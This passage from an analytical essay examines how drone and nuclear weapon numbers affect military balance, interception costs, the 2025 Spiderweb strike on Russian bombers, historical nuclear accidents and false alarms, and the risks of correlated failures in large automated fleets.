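where each of A attacking ships fires m accurate missiles, each of B defending ships can stop d missiles, and h hits put a ship out of action. Five warships that can each stop six missiles lose nothing to seven boats firing four missiles each, because the 28 missiles are fewer than the 30 they can stop. Ten boats fire 40 missiles, so ten get through, and if two hits disable a ship, all five are lost. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, argues that drones follow this pattern. A weaker force can then beat a stronger one by firing first, and bunching expensive ships or vehicles together becomes dangerous.

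### Lanchester's square law

An older theory of numbers in battle comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote during the First World War. He assumed that each side loses forces at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it:

- rate of change of A = −b × B
- rate of change of B = −a × A

Here a and b measure how quickly one unit of each side destroys enemy units. The quantity aA² − bB² stays constant during the fight. This gives the square law, which says that fighting strength grows with the square of numbers but only in proportion to the quality of each unit. If 1,000 units fight 500 equally good ones to the finish, the larger force wins with about 866 left. The smaller force would need units four times as effective to draw. It would do even worse if it fought in two groups of 250, one after the other, leaving the larger force with about 935 units.

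The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit, keeps firing for as long as it survives, and moves to a new target after destroying the last. Most attack drones do not fight this way. A drone that explodes on impact can destroy only one target, so 500 interceptor drones with an 80 percent success rate would destroy 400 of 1,000 attackers and leave 600, however long the fight lasted. The strength of such a fleet grows in proportion to its size, not to the square of its size. A shortage of pilots also limits the advantage of numbers, since an army with 10,000 drones and 100 pilots can fly only 100 at a time. The square law would be a much better fit for reusable drones armed with guns, if they had enough ammunition.

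Davis thinks Lanchester's advice to concentrate forces still holds for the short time when troops seize or defend a position. Before and after that, massed soldiers or vehicles attract drones. He estimates that one operator can attack an approaching tank six times before it comes close enough to fire back. An army therefore has to scatter, gather for the assault and scatter again, unless it has first destroyed or blinded the enemy's drones and sensors. A state that simply buys more tanks gains less from them than Lanchester's law predicts.

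### Why attack may benefit first and defence later

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that when two rivals both double their forces, the balance between them often changes. They write the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, then examine how it changes as both grow in a fixed ratio. They also compare the defender's investment with the smallest investment that would give the attacker a set level of success. In their main examples, growth favours the attacker at low levels of investment and the defender at high ones.

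Their model of an invasion shows why. A front has N points where the attacker might break through. The defender does not know which it will choose, and so spreads its forces evenly. The attacker packs as many troops as will fit, M, into as few points as possible. Each defending unit cancels B attacking units, so the force that breaks through at a fully packed point is

M − B × D/N.

The next table uses the values from Garfinkel and Dafoe's illustration: there are ten points, each defender cancels two attackers, and each point can hold at most one unit of force. The totals follow from their formula.

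| Force on each side | Defenders at each point | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

As both sides' forces grow, the extra attackers at first find thinly held points. Later the defender has enough troops everywhere, and surprise no longer helps because only so many attackers can fit in one place. France in 1940 may be a real example. Its fortified Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army went round it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

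They identify four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender that fully covers a point can stop nearly any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with too little cover.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds somewhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

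Missile attacks on a ship probably do not meet the second condition. If D interceptors face A missiles, each interceptor succeeds with probability P, and each missile that survives hits with probability Q, the expected number of hits is

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If the number of interceptors (D) grows in proportion to the number of missiles (A), the exponent stays the same and the number of hits grows in proportion to A. With one interceptor per missile, P = 0.8 and Q = 1, a hundred missiles score 20 hits and a thousand score 200. To prevent this increase, the ship would have to launch so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

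Defending drones might do better, because they can hover, coordinate and each take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider it "plausible but far from certain" that very large swarms will eventually favour the defence. Their argument covers swarms that defend a particular target against other swarms, and they acknowledge that it matters less if defenders rely mainly on guns or other weapons.

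As a rough estimate, if one defending drone can guard a patch of sky 50 metres by 50 metres, a dome with a radius of one kilometre around an air base would need about 2,500 drones, and one with a radius of ten kilometres around a city would need about 250,000. An FPV drone with an explosive payload usually flies for about 15 minutes, according to Choussat, so keeping even the smaller dome in place all day would take some 240,000 flights. Lighter drones could stay up longer, but a defender would probably have to launch them only when its sensors detected an attack. Full coverage is conceivable for a base with good warning but very unlikely for a whole country.

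There is little evidence on how large drone fleets change the military balance between states. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues complain in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most writing on new weapons has assumed, without testing, that these weapons favour the attacker.

### What interception costs in practice

Unlike the fixed defence in the salvo model, Ukraine's air defences have not collapsed. On the night before 1 June 2025, Russia launched 472 drones, its largest wave up to then. Trench Art's *Ukraine's Smuggled Drone Raid May Have Knocked Out an 8th Tu-95 Bomber* reports that about 10 percent of Russia's Shahed drones typically got through that year. At that rate, 47 of the 472 would have got through. The forum essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* gives a survival rate of 20 percent for an earlier campaign that knocked out a third of Ukraine's electricity grid in a week. The sources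 may measure success differently, but the share of drones getting through seems to have fallen while the attacks grew. Ukraine's defences have grown as well, so the war looks more like the last row of the salvo table than the middle one, though even a small share of a large attack can do great damage.

A defence can grow this way only if it is affordable. Destroying one drone costs i/p on average, where i is the price of a shot and p its chance of success. If that is more than the price of the drone, the attacker can add drones more cheaply than the defender can stop them. American forces have often spent more to destroy a drone than the drone cost. They bought 690 Coyote interceptors in fiscal year 2025 at $130,000 each, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*. If 80 percent of shots succeed, each kill costs about $160,000, at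 least eight times the price of the Houthi movement's drones, which Davis puts at $2,000 to $20,000.

Davis's more dramatic comparison, between those drones and the SM-3 interceptor at more than $15 million a shot, is misleading because the SM-3 is built to hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere, not low-flying drones. His report that the US Navy once used up a year's production of SM-3s in an hour is more useful, because it suggests a shortage that money cannot fix quickly. The Coyotes have the same problem, since all 690 would stop about 550 drones, little more than Russia launched that night.

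The same problem arose in the 2026 fighting around the Strait of Hormuz. Choussat writes that the United States was spending millions of dollars to intercept Shahed drones that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. If one interception cost $2 million and the drone $50,000, the defender would be paying 40 times as much as the attacker. Despite that imbalance, a $2 million shot is worth firing if it saves a tanker or a warship and enough interceptors remain for the next attack.

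Cheap interceptor drones could make destroying an attack drone less expensive than building one. Ukraine has increased production of drones that ram Shaheds in flight and, according to Trench Art, cost less than Shaheds. If an interceptor costs half as much as its target and more than half of attempts succeed, the defender spends less, on average, to destroy each target than the target cost.

The need to defend many cities reduces the saving from cheap interceptors. Suppose Russia can send 500 drones against any one of 20 cities, and interceptors cannot move between cities in time. If 80 percent of interceptors succeed, Ukraine needs 625 at each city, or 12,500 in all. Even if each interceptor costs a fifth as much as a Shahed, this stock costs five times as much as the attacking drones. But Ukraine uses up only 625 interceptors in each attack and keeps the rest, while Russia loses nearly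 all its drones every time. Cheap interceptors therefore require a large initial outlay but become better value the longer a war lasts.

Lasers need no ammunition, but enough drones arriving at once can still overwhelm them. A laser that needs five seconds to destroy a drone can stop only 12 if they stay in range for a minute, however little each shot costs. Microwave weapons could in principle disable several drones at once. Davis notes that both kinds of weapon need so much power that they remain tied to fixed sites or large ships, and that lasers have been "a couple years away" for more than a decade. Special coatings might also protect drones from them. Choussat adds that in cities, walls would shield drones from an electromagnetic pulse.

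Jamming can stop many drones very cheaply, but it rarely works for long. Davis reports that each side in Ukraine often adapts to the other's innovations in less than 12 weeks.

### American and Chinese purchases

The United States buys far fewer small drones than Ukraine makes. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years but delivered only hundreds in that time. In November 2025 the Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, said the Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million over the next two to three years. A million over three years would be about 330,000 a year, which Ukraine now produces in roughly two weeks.

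The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme planned to spend about $1 billion on more than 300,000 small attack drones by early 2028. That is about $3,300 each, several times the price of a basic Ukrainian FPV drone, partly because the US restricts the use of Chinese parts. The programme is also meant to provide orders large enough for manufacturers to justify building new factories, and in a long war those factories may matter more than the drones themselves.

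China does not publish comparable purchase totals, so outsiders cannot say how many attack drones its armed forces hold. Its industrial advantage is clearer, because Chinese companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and both armies in Ukraine have depended on Chinese components. China is also working on ways to use large numbers of drones together. The Cipher Brief describes a 2022 test in which a swarm found its way through a bamboo forest, though not under fire. In December 2025 China flew the Jiu Tian, a large drone designed to release smaller ones in the air.

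### Striking before a fleet disperses

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) expected autonomous weapons to cause an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Rivals can copy or steal the software that makes a weapon autonomous, so if one leading state fielded such weapons, others would soon follow. A lead would be hard to keep, which would give each state a reason to hurry.

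They argue that in a crisis, two swarms close to each other would have only a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack. Each side might fear losing its swarm unless it attacked first. Johnson describes the same use-them-or-lose-them pressure between nuclear-armed states in *Artificial intelligence, drone swarming and escalation risks in future warfare*.

The pressure to strike first depends on where the drones are kept. If a state keeps 10,000 drones in ten warehouses, ten accurate missiles might destroy them all. Each missile would destroy a thousand drones, far more weapons than a nuclear attacker could expect to destroy with one ten-warhead missile. If the state moves the drones to a thousand trucks, an attacker has to find a thousand targets. But a fleet on trucks is also ready to attack, so a rival that sees the warehouses emptying may decide to strike while it still can.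 A state can reduce this danger by keeping its drones dispersed in peacetime, but it then needs more guards and maintenance and faces a greater risk of theft.

States can also replace drones faster than missiles. At Ukraine's present rate of production, 10,000 FPVs take less than half a day to make. A government that can replace its losses this quickly has little reason to launch everything at the first alarm. Its factories, however, become more important targets than the drones it has already built, and factories are harder to hide than trucks. The pressure to launch early would be greater for a state that had bought its drones abroad, or that expected the first few days to decide the war, as in an attempt to seize an island.

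### The political cost of war

Altmann and Sauer also give three reasons why a government might plan an attack with autonomous drones. Fewer of its own soldiers would be at risk, the drones would be cheap, and a swarm coming from many directions would be hard to stop. They concede that a cheap weapon is not necessarily more likely to be used, but think the three reasons together create a strong incentive to strike first. They cite war games in which players took risks with uncrewed aircraft that they would have avoided with crewed ones.

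The war in Ukraine is a reason to doubt that drones keep deaths low in wars between comparable states. Choussat reports that drones cause 80 percent of the casualties there. Davis points out that drones also need people to load, repair and reprogram them, so an army with more drones may need more personnel. Drones make it politically easier to use force mainly when the other side cannot respond, as in American drone strikes on armed groups. Altmann and Sauer's argument about this political effect is strongest for such unequal conflicts, although they exclude them from their argument about escalation between swarms.

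Large drone fleets may also make some wars less likely by helping weaker states resist invasion. Choussat notes that Russia has lost a third of its fleet to a country without a navy. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, too far for most small attack drones to cross, but an invasion fleet would have to come within range of drones launched from Taiwan to land troops. Cheap short-range drones would therefore help Taiwan more than China, unless China could destroy them first or carry its own across the strait. A threat to sink the invaders is also more believable than a threat to attack Chinese cities, because attacking cities would invite far worse retaliation.

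Drones can also help a weak group attack. According to Davis, the United States spent $5 billion in a year on fighting the Houthis without noticeably reducing the $200 billion cost of their attacks to global shipping. The United States could not stop cheap attacks on ships at a price it was willing to pay, even though its forces could have beaten the Houthis in any open battle.

Better conventional defences could be dangerous if the state losing to them has nuclear weapons. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that a state at a disadvantage in automated conventional weapons might rely more on nuclear ones. Replying to the pessimists in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states already plan for conventional defeat, so a faster defeat need not undermine deterrence. He expects the outcome to depend mainly on how confident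 states are in their second-strike forces, because a government that fears for its nuclear weapons is more likely to take risks with automation.

Drones could directly weaken a state's confidence in its nuclear forces. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer suggested that swarms might attack nuclear launchers, antennas and sensors. They thought the possibility of such an attack would increase distrust even if nobody expected the attack to disarm a nuclear power. In 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack part of Russia's nuclear force.

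### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, in an operation known as Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 FPV drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Agents had smuggled the drones into Russia, and preparations had taken about 18 months. Operators controlled the launches over Russia's mobile phone network, while software trained to recognise Russian aircraft helped guide the drones. Two of the bases were more than 1,000 miles from Ukraine, far beyond an FPV's range.

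Estimates of the damage vary widely. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, and President Zelensky said the attack had destroyed or damaged 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. The Moscow Times' *Russia Faces Struggle to Replace Bombers Lost in Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025) reports that American officials thought up to 20 aircraft had been hit and about 10 destroyed. According to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, the military publisher Janes counted at least 22 destroyed or heavily damaged. Liang's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (2025) puts the most likely number destroyed at 12: seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four shorter-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane.

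That is about one aircraft for every ten drones. At $500 each, the 117 drones would have cost less than $60,000, although the trucks, agents and planning must have cost much more. Russia no longer makes either type of bomber, and it is struggling to build the newer Tu-160. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that the Russian air force had received only two of the four modernised Tu-160s due in 2025.

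The attack damaged Russia's nuclear force much less than headlines suggested. By CSIS's count, Russia had about 65 heavy bombers with a strategic nuclear role before the attack, so losing seven Tu-95s reduced that number by about 11 percent. Bombers are also the smallest part of Russia's nuclear force, according to estimates by Kristensen and colleagues.

| Where Russia's deployed strategic warheads are | Warheads |
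|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 892 |
| Submarines | 704 |
| Heavy bomber bases | 200 |

If Russia had lost every bomber and all 200 warheads at their bases, it would still have had about 1,600 warheads deployed on missiles. The attack probably destroyed no warheads. Russian bombers do not normally carry them, and Kristensen and colleagues think they are stored at the Engels and Ukrainka bases, while the confirmed losses were at Belaya and Olenya. The attack did more damage to Russia's ability to launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukraine, because the same bombers launch them.

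Russia's public reaction was muted. Its deputy foreign minister urged the United States and Britain to stop further escalation, and President Putin told President Trump that he would respond. Soon afterwards Russia flew Tu-22M3s over the Baltic, which The Jerusalem Post took as a sign that operations were continuing as normal. CSIS found no public sign that Russia had changed its nuclear posture, although the attack met one of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 doctrine, that of an attack on infrastructure that would disrupt a nuclear response.

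Carnegie Endowment (2025) concluded that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response within a local conventional war, but one case cannot support a general rule. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, the losses were limited, and Russia could retaliate with conventional missiles, as it was already doing. CSIS found that Russia had reacted more strongly when it believed Western governments had helped with a strike. A similar attack by the United States, or one that looked like preparation for a nuclear strike, would be far more dangerous.

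The attack still shows that nuclear weapons did not deter a state without any from striking part of a nuclear force. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* treats the fact that the attack could happen at all as more important than the drones' low cost. The attack also exposed an old weakness, because the Russian bombers stood in the open at known bases, like the American B-47s that Wohlstetter studied in the 1950s. Russia has since scattered its Tu-160s but moved most of its Tu-95s to Ukrainka, in the Far East. They are farther from Ukraine there, but one successful attack could now destroy most of them.

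A small drone carrying a kilogram of explosive is no threat to a missile silo that can withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch, and flying drones cannot reach a submerged submarine. Horowitz doubts that underwater drones will threaten submarines at sea soon, because small vehicles lack the power and communications to follow a submarine for long. Submarines in port and mobile missiles on the road are more exposed, though a small drone might damage them without destroying them.

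Drones threaten nuclear missiles less than they threaten the radars and transmitters that nuclear forces depend on, which are few, large, fixed and fragile. After Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, Moscow warned Washington that its response could be "asymmetrical". A government that lost several radars in one night could not be sure whether a nuclear attack was coming, even if all its missiles were intact. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, is reviewing how to defend them against drones, including what the law allows the defenders to do, according to DroneXL (2026).

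## How the risk of accident and loss of control grows with numbers

Weapons can also cause a disaster that no government chose. A bomb can burn in a plane crash, a warning system can report missiles that don't exist, and a mistaken command can set a drone moving. The simplest way to relate such events to numbers is to give each weapon the same small chance p of an accident in a year, and to assume that accidents are independent. With N weapons, the chance of at least one accident in a year is

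1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The table takes p as one in a million.

| Weapons | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Average accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | over 99.99% | 10 |

The formula overstates the effect of numbers if p, the chance of an accident with any one weapon, falls as the stockpile grows. A state with 10,000 weapons can spread the cost of a safer design over all of them. If p halves whenever the number of weapons doubles, the overall risk hardly changes.

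The table understates the effect if growth changes how a state keeps its weapons. Suppose a state moves 100 warheads from a guarded bunker onto 100 trucks to protect them from a first strike. If each truck makes one journey a week, and one journey in 100,000 ends in a serious accident, the yearly chance of an accident is about 5 percent, 500 times the figure in the table. A government that disperses its weapons may also let local commanders fire without further orders (pre-delegated authority), which increases the number of people who could misjudge a crisis and launch a weapon.

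Three kinds of risk depend on numbers in different ways:

- Accidents and theft increase with the number of weapons, how often crews move them and how many sites store them.
- The risk of a launch on a false alarm depends mainly on the warning systems and on how quickly leaders plan to fire.
- The risk of correlated failure depends on what the weapons have in common, such as software or a central command.

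### The American accident record

The Pentagon has acknowledged 32 serious accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Its definition of a serious accident covers loss, theft, contamination and the burning or explosion of a weapon's conventional explosives. The table sorts the official summaries by date and compares them with the approximate size of the stockpile. The summaries are reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981).

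| Period | Accidents | Average stockpile | Accidents a year per 10,000 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1959 | 19 | 3,600 | 5.3 |
| 1960–1968 | 12 | 27,000 | 0.5 |
| 1969–1980 | 1 | 26,000 | 0.03 |

The accident rate per weapon fell more than a hundredfold, and the yearly number of accidents fell even though the stockpile was much larger than in the 1950s. Flying explains most of this decline, since 27 of the 32 accidents involved aircraft. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The physicist Ralph Lapp said that "only a single switch" had kept one of them from detonating. B-52 crashes at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 spread radioactive material over a wide area. The United States then stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock, partly because of these accidents and partly because the flights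 were expensive and new missiles had made them less necessary.

Missiles on the ground can have accidents too. In 1980 an Air Force repairman in Arkansas dropped a wrench socket into a silo, where it punctured a missile's fuel tank. The missile exploded about eight and a half hours later, killing one person and throwing the warhead 600 feet. Nukestrat's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents* lists this as the most recent known American accident.

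The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an accidental nuclear explosion was virtually guaranteed "simply because sheer numbers of weapons are increasing". In 1981, the Center for Defense Information also predicted that more weapons would bring more accidents. The public record doesn't confirm either forecast, but the 1981 prediction was never properly tested because the American stockpile stayed near 24,000 weapons for most of the 1980s.

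The official list omits many accidents and incidents. The Air Force disclosed 125 accidents at its Titan missile sites between 1975 and 1979, none of which are on the list. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a declassified military list, is 225 pages long. Many of these events were probably minor, but the sharp fall in the table applies only to accidents that met the Pentagon's definition.

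The American military has lost track of some of its nuclear weapons, though none is known to have been stolen. In 2007 a B-52 flew from North Dakota to Louisiana carrying six nuclear weapons without its crew's knowledge, and the weapons sat unsecured until the next day. Such lapses become more likely as a stockpile requires more bases, convoys and people. In 1981 nearly 120,000 people had access to American nuclear weapons or weapons-grade material.

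### False alarms

Several false alarms have reached senior officers or political leaders. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes four of them:

- In 1979 someone left a training tape in a computer at the American air defence headquarters, and officers briefly believed that a Soviet attack had begun.
- In 1980 a faulty computer chip produced a warning of 2,200 Soviet missiles. President Carter's national security adviser was about to call him when the headquarters realised its mistake.
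- In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought an attack with only five made no sense and reported a malfunction.
- In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket looked enough like an American submarine missile for aides to bring President Yeltsin the Russian nuclear briefcase.

Halving the number of warheads would not have made any of these alarms less likely, but stockpile size can affect how people respond to them. Petrov could dismiss a report of five missiles because the United States had more than a thousand. The report would have been easier to believe if the United States had owned only twenty. A larger second-strike force could also make a mistaken launch less likely, because its owner has less need to launch on warning. If leaders do launch by mistake, the harm depends on how many warheads are on high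 alert.

Independent warning systems make false alarms much easier to catch. Suppose two systems each give five false alarms a year, and each alarm lasts ten minutes. The alarms would overlap by chance about once in a thousand years. But if one alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected both systems, both would give a false alarm at the same time about once every 20 years. In 1979 a training tape caused a false alarm, which the early-warning radars exposed because the tape had not affected them.

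Kimball worries that artificial intelligence will leave commanders less time to judge such warnings and encourage them to trust a machine's analysis over their own. He proposes automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation. This would address the danger more directly, because a leader who can safely wait a day is much less likely to act on a false alarm that is corrected within ten minutes.

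### Whether the record shows safety

The United States has never had even a partial accidental nuclear explosion, despite what Reese, in a document for a military medical course, calls "very severe stresses" on the weapons in accidents. That record is impressive, but it rests on at most 18 of the 32 accidents, because in at least 14 the nuclear material was not inside the weapon and a nuclear explosion was impossible. If each of the other 18 had carried a 15 percent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of having none would still have been about one in twenty.

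In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan compared two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. According to high-reliability theory, well-trained organisations that keep learning from mistakes can run hazardous systems with very few accidents. According to normal accident theory, which comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, some systems are so complex and fast-moving that serious accidents are inevitable. Borrie (2014) also applies normal accident theory to nuclear alert and launch systems in *A Limit to Safety*.

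Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls behind an apparently excellent safety record. *Limits of safety*, a summary of his argument, gives three reasons for pessimism. Adding backup devices to a complex organisation often creates hidden faults that disable several of them at once. When parts of a system depend closely on each other, one failure quickly causes more. And people protect their own interests, which limits what an organisation learns from its mistakes. Sagan expected new nuclear states to face even greater risks.

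Backups can fail together, as they did in the Fukushima disaster of 2011, when the tsunami flooded 12 of the nuclear plant's 13 backup generators. If each generator had an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would be about one in 85 billion.

There is also good evidence for high reliability. Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme for checking design, materials and construction, and by 2016 had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could copy this, and points out that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents.

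The American nuclear record partly supports both sides. The steep fall in accidents is hard to reconcile with the idea that military organisations barely learn, but much of the learning came late. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air for two years after Palomares, until the crash at Thule. Fixes could also create new dangers. After a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb beside a house in South Carolina in 1958, the Air Force ordered crews to lock their bombs in place, which made accidental drops less likely but crashes more dangerous. I think Sagan is right that a long run without an explosion is weak evidence about rare failures, though his theory can't be used to calculate how likely those failures are.

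### One fault in many drones

If small drones failed independently, their accidents would be frequent but limited. At one accident per million drones a year, a stockpile of ten million would have ten accidents a year, each involving about a kilogram of explosive.

Shared software can concentrate accidents into rare but very large failures. Suppose a state has 100,000 armed drones, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking the wrong target in a given year. On average, ten drones will do so each year. If the failures are independent, the number will almost never exceed 30. If they all come from one fault in common software, the average is still ten, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance each year that all 100,000 drones attack the wrong targets, and otherwise none do. Making the fleet ten times as large would multiply the size of this failure by ten without changing its probability.

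Scharre argues that human judgement gives armies some protection against simultaneous failures, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment. Identical machines can all fail in the same way at once. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line, because testing had not revealed how the software would react.

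Most known fleet-wide failures have put weapons out of action rather than caused them to attack. In December 2023 the US military grounded all its Osprey aircraft a week after a crash off Japan killed eight people (Copp, *US military grounds entire fleet of Osprey aircraft*, 2023). In May 2025 more than a dozen drone boats running the same software, made by the American company Anduril, went idle because they had not followed their instructions (*Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, The Daily Upside, citing *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’*, The Wall Street Journal, 2025). The fault itself would kill nobody, but it could leave a state that depended on such a fleet undefended.

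A mistaken command can be more dangerous when it reaches many weapons at once. In June 2025 an operator on a dock in California accidentally switched off a safety lock on a drone boat while another vessel was towing it. The drone sped away and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, recounts that the captain escaped serious injury and that engineers later added a physical button to block such commands. The mistake affected one unarmed boat, but if the same command had gone to a thousand armed ones, taking three minutes to stop them might have been too slow to prevent serious harm.

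The possible deaths from one faulty update, stolen credential or mistaken order are roughly

g × N × s,

where N is the number of armed drones ready to fly within reach of people, g the share of them that the command reaches, and s the average number of deaths per drone. With ten million ready drones, and one in ten killing someone, a command that reached them all could kill a million people. One that reached a thousandth of them could kill a thousand. Drones in crates, without batteries or explosives, would not count towards N, so a large stockpile need not be very dangerous in this way if few of its drones are deployed.

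Armed forces have reasons to bring more drones under central control. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new American command is meant to combine and improve drone operations. Shared networks and updates would increase g, although sharing a headquarters does not mean that a single computer message can reach every drone.

### Seizing a fleet that already exists

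Turchin argues that a standing robotic army would greatly reduce the skill needed for mass killing. Normally, someone who wanted to kill millions of people would have to design, build and distribute the weapons. If a government had already done so, the attacker would only need to gain control of them. Turchin thinks even a simple program could then be enough, so the danger would not depend on superintelligent AI.

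Turchin is right that an attacker would no longer have to build a drone fleet, but he leaves out how hard it might be to take control of one. Seizing a well-protected fleet could require exceptional skill, and if people had to load and launch each drone, many of them would have a chance to refuse. His argument is strongest for a fleet that stays armed, can find people by itself and obeys a central command. No known fleet comes close to that at the scale he has in mind. A government that built one would rely on the security of its command system to protect its own population as well as its enemies'.

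### When two fleets react to each other

Scharre also worries about automated weapons that work as intended but react badly to each other. He compares them with stock-trading programs. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. Nobody could have tested all the programs together because competing firms keep their software secret, and armies have even more reason to do so.

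The number of weapons affects how much damage such a reaction can do. Suppose each attacking drone leads the other side's software to launch k drones in reply on average, and each round takes a second. If k is 0.5, the exchange dies out after an average of two drones. If k is 1.5, it keeps growing until one side runs out, which takes about 16 seconds if each side has 1,000 drones and about 33 if each has a million. A thousand times as many drones would only double the time people had to intervene. Real drones would take longer to launch and arrive, but the ratio between the two times would be the same.

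Stock exchanges now use "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, they triggered more than 1,000 halts. No outside authority can stop both sides in a war, so each government would have to build limits into its own weapons and accept that an enemy might not.

### Safeguards and their costs

Dividing a fleet into separate command groups limits how many drones one command can reach. Suppose thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of obtaining the credentials for any one group. If a million drones form a single group, the annual chance of losing control of them all is 1 percent. With ten independent groups, the chance of losing at least one rises to 9.6 percent, but each contains only 100,000 drones. The expected loss is 10,000 drones a year in both cases. Separation therefore makes the worst case much less likely and smaller incidents more common.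 This is a good tradeoff if the main fear is a global catastrophe, but a worse one if 100,000 stray drones would be enough to start a war. Separation also requires more staff and makes it harder to concentrate the fleet in an emergency.

Running different programs across a fleet protects against a fault in any one of them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of a recent competition, so its fleet may get some variety just from having several suppliers. But each program needs its own testing. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code, or 2,000 to 10,000 errors in a program of 20 million lines. Different programs may also depend on the same chips, maps or update service, the kind of hidden connection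 that Sagan warned about.

Turchin suggests making drones switch off after ten hours and stay within a set area. A time limit would make little difference for small attack drones, whose batteries last only minutes, but could matter for drones that search for targets for long periods. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that hunts for radars, can fly for more than two and a half hours, and its operators may be unable to recall it. Drones can also be programmed to stop attacking when they lose contact with their operators, but an enemy could then disable them by jamming. An army that expects heavy jamming will be tempted to let its drones keep attacking without contact.

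Cost is another obstacle to protecting cheap weapons. A $100 safety device adds almost nothing to the price of a nuclear warhead, but it adds a fifth to the price of a $500 drone. Fitting it to a million drones would cost $100 million. Scharre warns that armed forces may not give autonomous weapons the special treatment that nuclear weapons get, because each one seems much less dangerous.

Human approval can stop a fault from repeating, but it doesn't reliably prevent the first mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defences shot down two friendly aircraft. In one case, the system mistook a British jet for a missile, and the operator accepted the identification. In the other, the operator made the system ready without realising that it would then fire automatically. Operators could still halt the system after each mistake. A fully autonomous Patriot might have kept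 firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles.

Approving every attack takes more operator time as fleets grow. If each decision takes ten seconds, one person needs almost 28 hours to approve 10,000 attacks, and 1,000 people need 100 seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the American policy group ARI, proposes a minimum review time because operators without at least a few seconds to think may approve everything. Commanders could waive the rule, and urgent defensive systems would be exempt. Those exceptions are hard to avoid when missiles are seconds away. But if they covered large drone fleets defending themselves against each other, they would remove the delay where a runaway exchange was most likely.

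## What much faster industrial growth would do to weapon numbers

The number of available workers limits how fast weapons industries can expand today. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that if AI and robots removed that limit, industrial output could double every few years or even months. They warn that a nuclear war would be more destructive if the world economy had made a thousand times more warheads. A thousand times today's military stockpile would be about 9.7 million warheads, nearly 140 times the Cold War peak.

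### How industry could build more industry

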